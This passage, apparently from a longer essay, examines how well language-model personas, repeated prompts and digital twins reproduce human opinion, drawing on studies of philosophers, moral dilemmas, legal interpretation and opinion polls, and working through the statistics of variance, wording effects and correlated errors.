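| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The 0.062 figure comes from the 277 philosophers, and the 0.29 figure from all 1,785 in the full survey. A variance of 0.062 means that philosophers typically differed from the average answer by about one step on the scale, such as from "lean towards" to "accept". GPT-5.1's personas differed by about two thirds of a step. On 10 of the questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

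Some of the models' answers followed the profiles far too closely. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Among the models' personas, the difference averaged 69 points. GPT-5.1's answers showed a correlation of 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, which says that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The full survey found no significant link between the two.

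The models' answers were closest to the philosophers' own on other minds, with a typical error of 0.11, and furthest away on immortality, with an error of 0.49. Shi and Haupt conclude that models do well where the profession has a consensus and badly where personal conviction matters, as with religion and capital punishment. That is probably right, but the pattern depends more on how much philosophers disagree about each question than on the models. A program that gave the average human answer for every philosopher would have an error of about 0.04 on other minds, where philosophers barely differ, and about 0.41 on arguments for God's existence, where they differ most. The models' errors on these two questions were 0.11 and 0.45, so knowing each philosopher's profile did not make them more accurate than this program.

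### Why best guesses vary less than people

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature zero, so each persona gave the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability for someone with that profile. Even if those probabilities matched philosophers' views perfectly, this method would produce misleading patterns.

Suppose a group of philosophers is half ethicists and half logicians, and 60% of the ethicists and 40% of the logicians accept some view. The correlation between specialism and view is 0.2. If a model is given only these percentages and used to predict each person's answer, its best strategy is to predict yes for every ethicist and no for every logician. These predictions will be right 60% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible with that information. But the correlation between specialism and view in the predictions is 1, because specialism determines every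 predicted answer.

Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance within each specialism has fallen from 0.24 to zero. The variance over the whole group is still 0.25, because the model answers yes for one specialism and no for the other. If 60% of the logicians accepted the view too, the model would answer yes for everyone, and the overall variance would fall from 0.24 to zero.

The overall variance can't rise if the model guesses each group's average instead of its likeliest answer. The variance of people's answers always splits into two parts:

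total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

The guesses keep the variance between specialties but lose the variance within them. In the original example, the guess would be 0.6 for every ethicist and 0.4 for every logician, so the variance would be 0.01 instead of 0.25.

The same thing seems to have happened with real philosophers. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between that specialism and theism was 0.88, which Shi and Haupt count as accurately reflecting the human pattern. But with those two percentages, the correlation can't be above about 0.61, whatever the share of specialists. GPT-5.1 was right about the direction of the link but exaggerated its strength. Guessing the most likely view for each philosopher would also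 exaggerate it, because the best guess is theism for every specialist and atheism for everyone else, which would give a correlation of 1.

A model's best guesses could also increase the 26-point difference between specialists in ancient philosophy and other philosophers to 69 points, if the Aristotelian account is the most popular among the specialists but not among the others. This could happen even if the model doesn't estimate that nearly all the specialists are Aristotelians.

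The link with the philosophy of biology is harder to justify. If these specialists hold much the same views on personal identity as other philosophers, a well-informed guesser would predict no difference between the two groups. Four of the seven models presented the specialists as more likely to hold the biological view, by an average of 43 points. A gap that large would make the biological view the specialists' favourite, whereas in the profession as a whole the psychological view is more than twice as popular. A real difference too small for the survey to detect wouldn't justify that. The models seem to have matched the word "biology" in the specialism to the word "biological" in the answer. They may have done something similar with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, which three of them strongly associated with specialists in logic.

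The temperature-zero results are still relevant to people who use personas this way, because anyone who counted the 277 answers as a poll would badly underestimate how much philosophers disagree. But the setting accounts for some of the apparent stereotyping, since it amounts to asking for a best guess. At a higher temperature, the same profile could yield different answers, though they might still vary too little, because post-training sharpens a model's preferences. Shi and Haupt leave the higher-temperature experiment to future work.

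### Which results survive the missing data

The 277 philosophers' profiles contained only 19% of the possible answers, or about 53 per question. The main reason is probably that many philosophers made only some of their answers public. Shi and Haupt suggest that philosophers skip questions outside their expertise, but 60% of respondents to the full survey answered even Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers don't know well. If philosophers made public the views they felt surest of, the profiles would include too many firm positions, and the human variance of 0.062 would be too high.

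Missing answers like these most weaken the study's findings about which views go together. For example, philosophers who think the mind is physical tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation for every pair of questions and compared the human pattern with each model's. The match was very poor, between 0.04 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But if the missing answers were scattered at random, only about 10 philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations based on 10 people are mostly noise, so even a perfect model would have matched them poorly.

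The sample also contained fewer than five specialists each in ancient philosophy and the philosophy of biology, so its own figures for these groups mean very little. Shi and Haupt acknowledge this and use the full survey as a check. They also seem to have become more careful about causes. An early draft describes the loss of variety as "driven in part by" exaggerated specialisms, while the April 2026 version of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* describes it as "associated in part with" them.

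The finding of lower variance is more secure. It appeared in all seven models, and averaging over 100 questions evens out much of the noise. Selective publication might account for some of the gap, but it would take a lot of selection to explain all of it, since human variance was more than twice that of five of the models. The exaggerated links with specialisms also remain where the comparison uses the full survey, though best guesses explain many of them. The false link with the philosophy of biology is the clearest evidence that models misunderstand how philosophers think, but it concerns only one specialism and one question.

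### Physicists and philosophers on scientific realism

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, a study of a narrower debate. They used a survey about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. In it, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo answer as each of these people, describing the physicists by field, experience and type of work, and the philosophers by their declared position in the debate.

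The personas' mean rating of a statement differed from the real mean by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the gap was 0.3 points on whether electrons exist but reached 24.6 on whether general relativity is only a tool for making predictions. OpenAI had released the model before the survey appeared, so it couldn't have memorised the results. The philosophers' half of the test was easier, however, because describing a persona as a structural realist already indicates much of what it should say. Newer models did no better on the physicists. GPT-4's average gap was 8.6 points and GPT-5-nano's was 8.5.

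Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the two populations hold very similar views on average. Whether a difference of 8 or 9 points is small depends on what one wants to know. The paper also combines the ratings into a single realism score, on which real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers. The physicist personas scored 7.7 points lower than the physicists they imitated, and so below the real philosophers. The model's physicists still scored 2.3 points above its philosophers, so a reader could have learned from its answers which profession leans more towards realism, but not how realist either one is.

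The personas' answers also varied less than people's, as in Shi and Haupt's study. The standard deviation of the human ratings was larger by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings of a statement tended to cluster at one end of the scale or spread across all of it, while the personas' ratings clustered around a moderate value. When people disagree this widely, almost any moderate answer falls within their range, yet Pizzochero and Dellaferrera take the overlap between the two ranges as a sign of close resemblance.

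The personas scored higher on coherence than people did, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers, and the researchers suggest that this might make machines the better philosophers. They measured coherence by reversing each person's ratings of the anti-realist statements, taking the standard deviation of all the person's ratings, and subtracting it from 50. Someone who answered 50 to everything would have a standard deviation of zero and get the highest possible score without taking any position. Someone who was certain that electrons exist but doubted that our best theories are true would lose points, although philosophers have defended that combination, called entity realism, for decades. Much of the personas' lead could therefore come from their moderate answers.

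## What repeated and reworded questions show

If you ask a model the same question hundreds of times, its answers will usually vary, and that spread can be mistaken for a poll. Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 times, in a new conversation each time, whether it is wrong to read a partner's text messages, and it answers yes 900 times. The result looks like a survey of 1,000 people in which 90% disapproved.

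Answers to a moral question can vary for at least four reasons. The temperature setting makes each answer partly random, so a model can respond differently to identical words. A change in the wording or format can change the answer. Another model, or a newer version of the same one, may answer differently. People also disagree about the question. The 1,000 repeats keep the wording and the model fixed and involve no people, so they measure only the randomness, called *sampling variability*.

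### What repetition can measure

If a model answers yes with probability p, the share of yes answers in n repeats has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.9 and n at 1,000, the standard error is 0.0095, or just under one percentage point. Another 1,000 repeats would very probably give a figure between 87% and 93%. The same formula applies to a random sample of 1,000 people, but each of those answers comes from a different member of the population, so a larger sample gives a better estimate of the population's true share, while more repeats only give a better estimate of the model's own probability.

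That probability depends on the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds of a one-word answer, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the model answers yes 99% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it answers yes every time. Apparent disapproval thus rises from 90% to 100% without any change in what people think about reading text messages.

Wording is a separate source of error. Suppose the share of yes answers depends on whether the question says "your partner" or "someone's partner", which option comes first, and whether the model must explain itself before answering. Over all the reasonable versions of the question, the share has a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the model's average over all these versions is 80%, while 70% of the population disapproves, so the model has a *bias* of 10 points. If someone tries w wordings and repeats each one m times, the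 typical error is

√(b² + s²/w + c²/(w × m))

Here b is the bias, s is the standard deviation between wordings, and c is the standard deviation of single answers to one wording, about 37 points in this example.

| Questions asked | Error from chance | Error from wording | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 times | 1 point | 15 points | 10 points | 18 points |
| 10 wordings, 100 times each | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points | 11 points |
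| 100 wordings, 10 times each | 1 point | 1.5 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 100 wordings, 1,000 times each | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | 10 points | 10 points |

With only one wording, the error from wording stays at 15 points even after a million repeats. Ten wordings reduce it to about 5 points, provided they differ as much as reasonable wordings do. Ten near-copies of one sentence would have mostly the same error. Nothing in the table reduces the bias, because every answer comes from the same model, and only a comparison with people can reveal it.

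### How far wording and format move a verdict

The 15 points are invented, but experiments show that wording can matter much more than chance. The most detailed is by van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole" and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each one in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 did so. Four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

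| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one of three repeats differed) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark designed to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| A first-person retelling without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| A third-person retelling | 27.3% |
| A different model judging the same post | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that irrelevant details have no more effect than chance, which probably understates the effect slightly. The 8.3% figure for chance counts any disagreement among three repeats, while the rewriting figures compare one answer with the majority of those three. Measured the same way, the figure for chance would be lower. For GPT-4.1, irrelevant details changed 7.3% of verdicts, although its repeats disagreed on only 3.9% of posts. The effect is still small compared with that of retelling the story from another point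 of view.

A small change in wording was enough to change the majority verdict on one of the posts. A man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink Earl Grey tea because caffeine had often made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the rewritten post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four blamed him.

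A person might react to that sentence too, since it makes the man sound less considerate. The study didn't test the rewritten posts on people, so it can't show whether the models change their verdicts more easily than human readers do. But anyone who took a model's verdict on the original post as a sign of what people think would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the rewritten one, even though it describes the same events.

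Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the format on a smaller sample. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The researchers describe format as the largest influence they found, but this is less certain than the effect of point of view, because the smaller sample had an unusually large share of posts on which models change their verdicts easily. They chose it to contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those were the most stable.

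When the models received the post with no instructions, which is closer to how people use them, they mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they had to pick a label. These figures are rough, because another model sorted the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time. But they agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the advice implicated the narrator, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

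Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

Khan and colleagues showed that a small change in format can remove an apparent moral view. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries in pairs, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time.

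Repeating the four-point version a thousand times would have measured the ranking precisely but would not have shown that it depended on the scale. The neutral answers make it hard to say which of the two results is GPT-4o's view, let alone whose opinions it reflects. The ranking may still mean something, because people who choose a neutral option in a survey may also lean one way when pressed.

### Whether a wavering model marks a disputed question

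Chance variation in a model's answers could still be connected to human disagreement. If people argue about a case, the training text probably contains both sides, and the model's answers may vary between them. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) offered early support for this. It tested 28 models on *MoralChoice*, a new set of two-option dilemmas. The set has 687 clear dilemmas, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life.

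Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, summarize the results. The researchers put each dilemma to the models in six ways, using three forms of question and both orders of the two actions. In clear cases, most models chose the action that human annotators preferred. In ambiguous cases, most models had high *entropy*, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. For two options it is

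−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when a model always chooses the same action, about 0.47 when it splits 90 to 10, and 1 when it splits evenly.

However, as with the census questions, a model that always picks the first option will appear evenly split once a researcher averages over both orders. Shi and Scherrer therefore distinguish *certainty*, which means giving the same answer each time the same form of a question is repeated, from *consistency*, which means giving the same answer across different forms. The model that always picks the first option is certain but inconsistent. Only a model that is consistent across forms and uncertain within each can reasonably be described as having no strong opinion.

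Wavering was also an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Eleven of the 28 models preferred faking a foul in basketball, which the annotators had classed as clearly wrong. Four large commercial models had firm and similar preferences in many ambiguous cases. Shi and Scherrer suggest that these preferences came from the models' extensive training on human ratings.

Later models resembled those four more than the other 24. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 302 dilemmas from the ambiguous half of the collection to 22 models and collected 60 answers to each dilemma from each model. Each dilemma set a moral rule, such as "do not kill", against a reason to break it. Nineteen of the models usually followed the rule, and newer models from most companies did so more firmly than older ones.

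The models had changed since 2023, but the dilemmas had not become any clearer, and post-training sharpens whatever preference a model has. A firm answer from a current model is therefore weak evidence that people agree. An answer that varies when the question is repeated seems more useful. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the posts on which a model's repeated answers varied were also the ones on which rewriting tended to change its verdict, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. This suggests that these posts are near the line between two verdicts, though it doesn't show what share of people would choose each one.

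#### When the facts change too

Sauter and Schirmer mainly studied changes that ought to matter to at least some people. They rewrote the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victim's suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

This kind of variation shouldn't be averaged away as error, because people's answers also depend on the details of a dilemma. Someone who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their child. A model that tracked human opinion would change its answer in the same cases and by similar amounts. To test this, the researchers gave 132 people 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of each. People were 12.2 points more likely to break the rule for someone close, 10.5 points more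 likely when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points more likely when the benefits were explicit. Most models, by contrast, reacted most strongly to explicit benefits.

The contrast is suggestive, but only about 33 people can have seen each version of a dilemma, and a 4-point gap between two of the human averages could easily be chance. The comparison of the original dilemmas is clearer. For each dilemma, the researchers sorted people and models into three bands: mostly keeping the rule, mostly breaking it, or roughly divided. GPT-4o Mini, the best match in the results they list, was in the same band as people on 13 of the 20.

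### Asking several models

If one model's repeats can't stand in for people, a questioner might try ten different models. This does introduce new variation, but ten models are worth ten independent sources only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

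The average of k independent models would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent models. A hundred would count as about 1.66, and no number of models could count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. These figures are too high if the models all lean the same way, because the formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions.

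Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public explanation.

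That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't go into the formula as r. On a scale where chance agreement is 0 and full agreement is 1, it is about 0.4. The same study reports a correlation from a different task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and the differences correlated at about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. At that correlation, the 20 models count as about 1.5 independent ones.

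Part of the 0.65 correlation comes from the method. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score, so if the person was unusually harsh on one résumé, all 20 models seemed to make the same error. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, though they concern facts rather than opinions. On moral cases, the agreement rates that Machidon and colleagues reported for three leading models imply an error correlation of roughly 0.55, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

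More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The models most worth consulting therefore add the least to each other on a panel. If ten of them agree, that is still some evidence, but it counts for much closer to one opinion than to ten.

### Thirty answers to a judge's question

The American judge Kevin Newsom has made the best-known case for the opposite reading, that variation between a model's repeated answers makes it a better likeness of the public. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a longer sentence for a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, because under the court's precedents he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom agreed that the precedents settled the case but thought the court had misread the phrase in those earlier decisions.

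Judges often interpret a legal text by asking what its words ordinarily mean. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT and Claude. Claude gave a slightly different answer when he asked again, which worried him. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but he found that they consistently described tangible force, applied by a body or an object.

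Newsom reasoned that the ideal test would be a survey of every living speaker of American English. Like the models' answers, theirs would differ slightly but share a "common core", which is what he means by ordinary meaning. Since models learn from real people's language, he came to see the slight variation in the models' answers as a virtue. He called his experiment small and not perfectly scientific, and he proposed using models to supplement traditional tools such as dictionaries, not replace them.

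This argument has some merit. Pretraining pushes a base model to match the frequencies in its text, so variation in its continuations can reflect variation among writers. Word meaning is also a more promising subject than moral opinion, because few people write about trolley problems, but everyone who writes uses words, and Newsom wanted to know how they use them. He was also looking for what the answers had in common and didn't treat their frequencies as percentages of the public.

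But he was asking assistants, whose post-training had already narrowed their answers. The answers read like one author's entry with the details varied by chance, rather than replies from 30 passers-by. Nine of ChatGPT's ten answers and nine of Claude's mention handcuffs. Most of them also follow the same plan, with a formal definition, some examples and a note on where the phrase is used.

The variation that Newsom set aside as marginal also included a point that matters in court. Four of Claude's ten answers gave blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. Other appeals courts have approved the longer sentence in cases where robbers, besides using guns, blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. The ten answers show how often Claude happened to give this example, but they can't show what share of Americans would count it as restraint.

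People can also agree on a definition but disagree about how to apply it. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, who wrote separately in the same case, counted five other appeals courts that required something more physical than pointing a gun, and four that, like her own, did not. Those judges were interpreting a legal rule and are not a sample of the public. But they disagreed about whether a particular act fell under the phrase, and asking models or people to define the phrase can't measure that kind of disagreement. Newsom noted that other researchers had asked models to apply the phrase to the facts, and said he was open to a better question.

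According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), his method assumes that the phrase has one correct meaning and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Most critics have challenged the second assumption. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to questions of legal interpretation with people's answers to similar questions, and found at best a moderate correlation. Slight changes in a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion, so a party to a lawsuit could choose the format that favoured its side. Grimmelmann (2025), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, called the results of such experiments "brittle and arbitrary".

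These replies seem to answer Newsom's argument about variation. His 30 answers all came from one wording, so they could show that chance had little effect on the core of the definition, but not whether another wording would have changed it. The moderate correlation with people is a more basic problem, and repeating the question could never have revealed it.

### How many people a model is worth

A model's answers can be biased and still contain information. One way to express how much is the *effective sample size*: the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be as informative as the model's. By the formula for the standard error, a source with a typical error of e is roughly equivalent to

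n = p(1 − p)/e²

people. In the example of the text messages, 70% of the population disapproved, so p is 0.7. Asking with one wording 1,000 times left a typical error of 18 points, which makes the 1,000 answers worth about 6 people. Using ten wordings raises this to 17 people. Because of the 10-point bias, the number can never exceed 21.

In real cases nobody knows the bias in advance. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate its effect from questions that people have already answered. For each question, they collect persona answers, using profiles based on real respondents. They use the first k answers to calculate a confidence interval, a range that should contain the human average. When k is small, the range is wide and usually contains it. As k grows, the range narrows around the model's average and becomes more likely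 to exclude the human one.

In the paper's example, the human average on a question is 40% and the model's is 60%. By about 18 answers, the range has become too narrow to include 40%, and further answers only make the wrong figure look more precise. The researchers therefore look for the largest number of answers, k, at which the ranges still contain the human average on nearly all the questions. They had deliberately widened the ranges by a set factor, so they divide k by that factor to get the effective sample size.

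They applied the method to eight models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, aiming for ranges that would be right 95% of the time. On 385 of the US poll questions in OpinionQA, GPT-4o had the highest effective sample size, at about 58. On 412 school mathematics questions, which the models had to answer as pupils would, every model had an effective sample size of around 20 or lower.

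A random sample of 58 people would have a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question, compared with 3 points for a sample of 1,000. The smaller sample is enough to identify the majority when opinion is lopsided, but it's little help when the public splits 55 to 45.

The figure of 58 comes from a strict test. The ranges have to be right on nearly all the questions, so the result depends largely on the questions where the model is furthest from people. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the effective sample size is inversely proportional to the mismatch on questions where the model does nearly its worst. GPT-4o could therefore be closer to the public on a typical question than a sample of 58 people would be. A user who can't tell which questions are typical still has to allow for the larger mismatches.

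The estimate also depends on having polls of similar questions, and it applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt and subject. GPT-4o scored 58 when answering in the roles of many different Americans, so the number doesn't apply to the view it gives as its own.

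## Asking a model to predict people or to answer as them

A sociologist who doesn't believe in God can still tell you roughly how many Americans do. A language model can likewise predict what people think without giving their view as its own. In pretraining, it learns to predict what all kinds of people write, and its training text includes news stories that report what percentage of the public holds a view. Post-training then changes the views the assistant gives as its own. Developers have less reason to change what the model has learned about other people, since they and their raters generally want claims about opinion polls to be accurate.

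The model that Durmus and colleagues tested, for example, almost never called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, though about 31% of Americans did. It might still have estimated that share correctly if asked. Likewise, a model whose rules make it set out both sides of the abortion debate gives no evidence of public opinion when it answers as itself, but it could estimate quite well how the public divides.

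### Predicting the average person

Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for its own views and also asked it to predict the answers of someone from a named country. Asking for a prediction reduced the distance between the model's answers and that country's by only about a fifth. But the test probably understates how well the model could predict people's answers, because it compared a single model answer per question with the full spread of people's answers.

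Asking for an average avoids that problem. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked several versions of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. The questionnaire measures how much people value care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, 90,802 people had rated the questionnaire's statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted these ratings to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

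The models overestimated how strongly people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values overall, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In most countries, they underestimated how much people value equality and purity. The largest errors were for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers asked each question ten times, for a total of 103,680 answers, but repeating a question doesn't correct a systematic error in the answers.

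Language doesn't explain the result either. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages and prompted the models in those languages, but the models still underestimated people's moral concern outside the West. A different questionnaire, covering 63 countries and based on a theory of morality as cooperation, gave the same pattern.

Some of the mismatch could come from the human data. The participants took the survey online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than the average person the models were asked about. People in some countries also choose the top of a rating scale more readily than others do. A model that didn't allow for this would predict their survey answers badly, putting their ratings too low, without necessarily misjudging their morals.

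People make similar mistakes about one another. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants filled in a moral questionnaire as they thought a typical conservative would. Their answers about how much harm matters averaged 2.46, while the conservatives in the study averaged 3.43 when answering for themselves. So a model can predict moral values in Morocco poorly and still do no worse than an American who has never been there. These results are a reason to prefer surveys of Moroccans over the model's answers, but they don't show that one's own guess would be better.

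### Answering as many people

Researchers can also have a model answer as one person after another and count the answers, instead of asking it for a percentage. The resulting set of answers is called a *silicon sample*. A persona based on one real person's earlier answers or interview is called a *digital twin* of that person.

The idea had its best-known early success in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave a model descriptions of thousands of people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict how each person had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) recounts that the predictions matched people's votes 90% of the time. But most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so if a description includes the person's party, predicting a vote for that party's candidate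 will be nearly as accurate.

Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 people from interviews with them. The first version of their study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), found that the simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when asked again. This is a fair way to score a simulation because people change some of their answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a simulation that scores 85% has matched 68% of that person's answers.

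Even a high match rate has to be compared with a baseline, because a program that always gives the most popular answer can also score well. To find out whether twins resemble their own people, researchers have to check whether the twins' answers differ from one another in the same way the people's answers do.

Companies that sell simulated respondents can also cite favourable results. CMOtech UK, a marketing news site, reported on a test of a product from Electric Twin. Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist who commented on behalf of the study, said that on most questions its simulated respondents "landed within the same range" as real people. How much this shows depends on how closely the human samples agreed with one another, since a wide range is easy to land within.

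### Averages without the people behind them

A silicon sample can match people's average answer even when it gets individuals wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on personas and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the personas' ratings varied less than people's. The relationships between traits and feelings were also often wrong. Verasight notes that the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period, which makes such studies harder to repeat.

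Those personas contained little detail, and the model was old. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin over 500 earlier survey answers from the person it was imitating, and ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. A twin's answers correlated with its person's at only about 0.2 on average, and twins given the full set of earlier answers did barely better than twins given only demographic facts.

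The paper's title refers to five distortions. The twins varied too little, and their answers stayed close to those the model gives without any profile. They were stereotyped, in that they resembled twins built from demographic facts more than they resembled the people themselves. They were more accurate for some groups than for others, and they leaned systematically, for instance towards favourable views of people and technology. Finally, they were more knowledgeable and more rational than the people they represented. This last distortion matters a good deal for opinion research, because many people have never thought about the question a pollster asks them.

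Park and colleagues have since tested their own simulations for the same distortions. Simulations built from people's detailed accounts of themselves matched those people's answers 70 to 73% of the time, more often than they matched the model's default answers. Simulations built from personas were still strongly stereotyped and matched those built only from demographics 75% of the time.

So the two groups of researchers disagree partly because they made their twins from different material. An interview may contain reasons and experiences that hundreds of multiple-choice answers leave out. The tests also differed, since Peng and colleagues used new studies, while the 85% figure came from the General Social Survey, whose questions social scientists have written about for decades. I expect any model to do better on those questions.

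Personas can also have the wrong combinations of attitudes. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and measured how much of the variation in the answers a single underlying dimension could explain. If a left–right scale explained everything, you could infer someone's view on abortion from their view on taxes. Real people's views are less predictable than that. A sample that combines views wrongly will mislead anyone who wants to know which views go together, even if the percentage for each view is right.

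### Differences between groups

Silicon samples are particularly bad at showing how groups differ, which is what many people use surveys to find out. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' persona answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven subjects, including health, crime and education. Using the survey's overall average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups.

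Knowing someone's group can make a prediction worse. Suppose 65% of graduates and 55% of other people support a policy, and the groups are the same size, so overall support is 60%.

| Prediction | Graduates | Others | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average for both groups | 60% | 60% | 5 points |
| Right average, difference too small | 62% | 58% | 3 points |
| Right average, difference three times too large | 75% | 45% | 10 points |
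| Average 6 points too high, difference too small | 68% | 64% | 6 points |

A model that gets the overall average right is more accurate than the simple method of giving every group the survey's average, as long as it predicts the difference between groups in the right direction and at less than twice its true size. If it exaggerates the difference more than that, it does worse than the simple method, even when it correctly identifies the more supportive group. An error in the overall average can also cancel the model's advantage. The comparison slightly favors the simple method, since nobody can use the survey's average without running the survey. But it shows that a silicon sample's separate figures for each group can be less accurate than a single figure for all of them.

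In Ratto's results, the models' errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups depending on the topic, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways. They also erased differences in what people reported about their access to services and other parts of daily life, which is the kind of thing one would ask a disadvantaged group about.

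The Pew Research Center, which runs its own public surveys, also tested digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

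Both faults could arise if each twin gives the likeliest answer for someone like it, as the simulated philosophers did.

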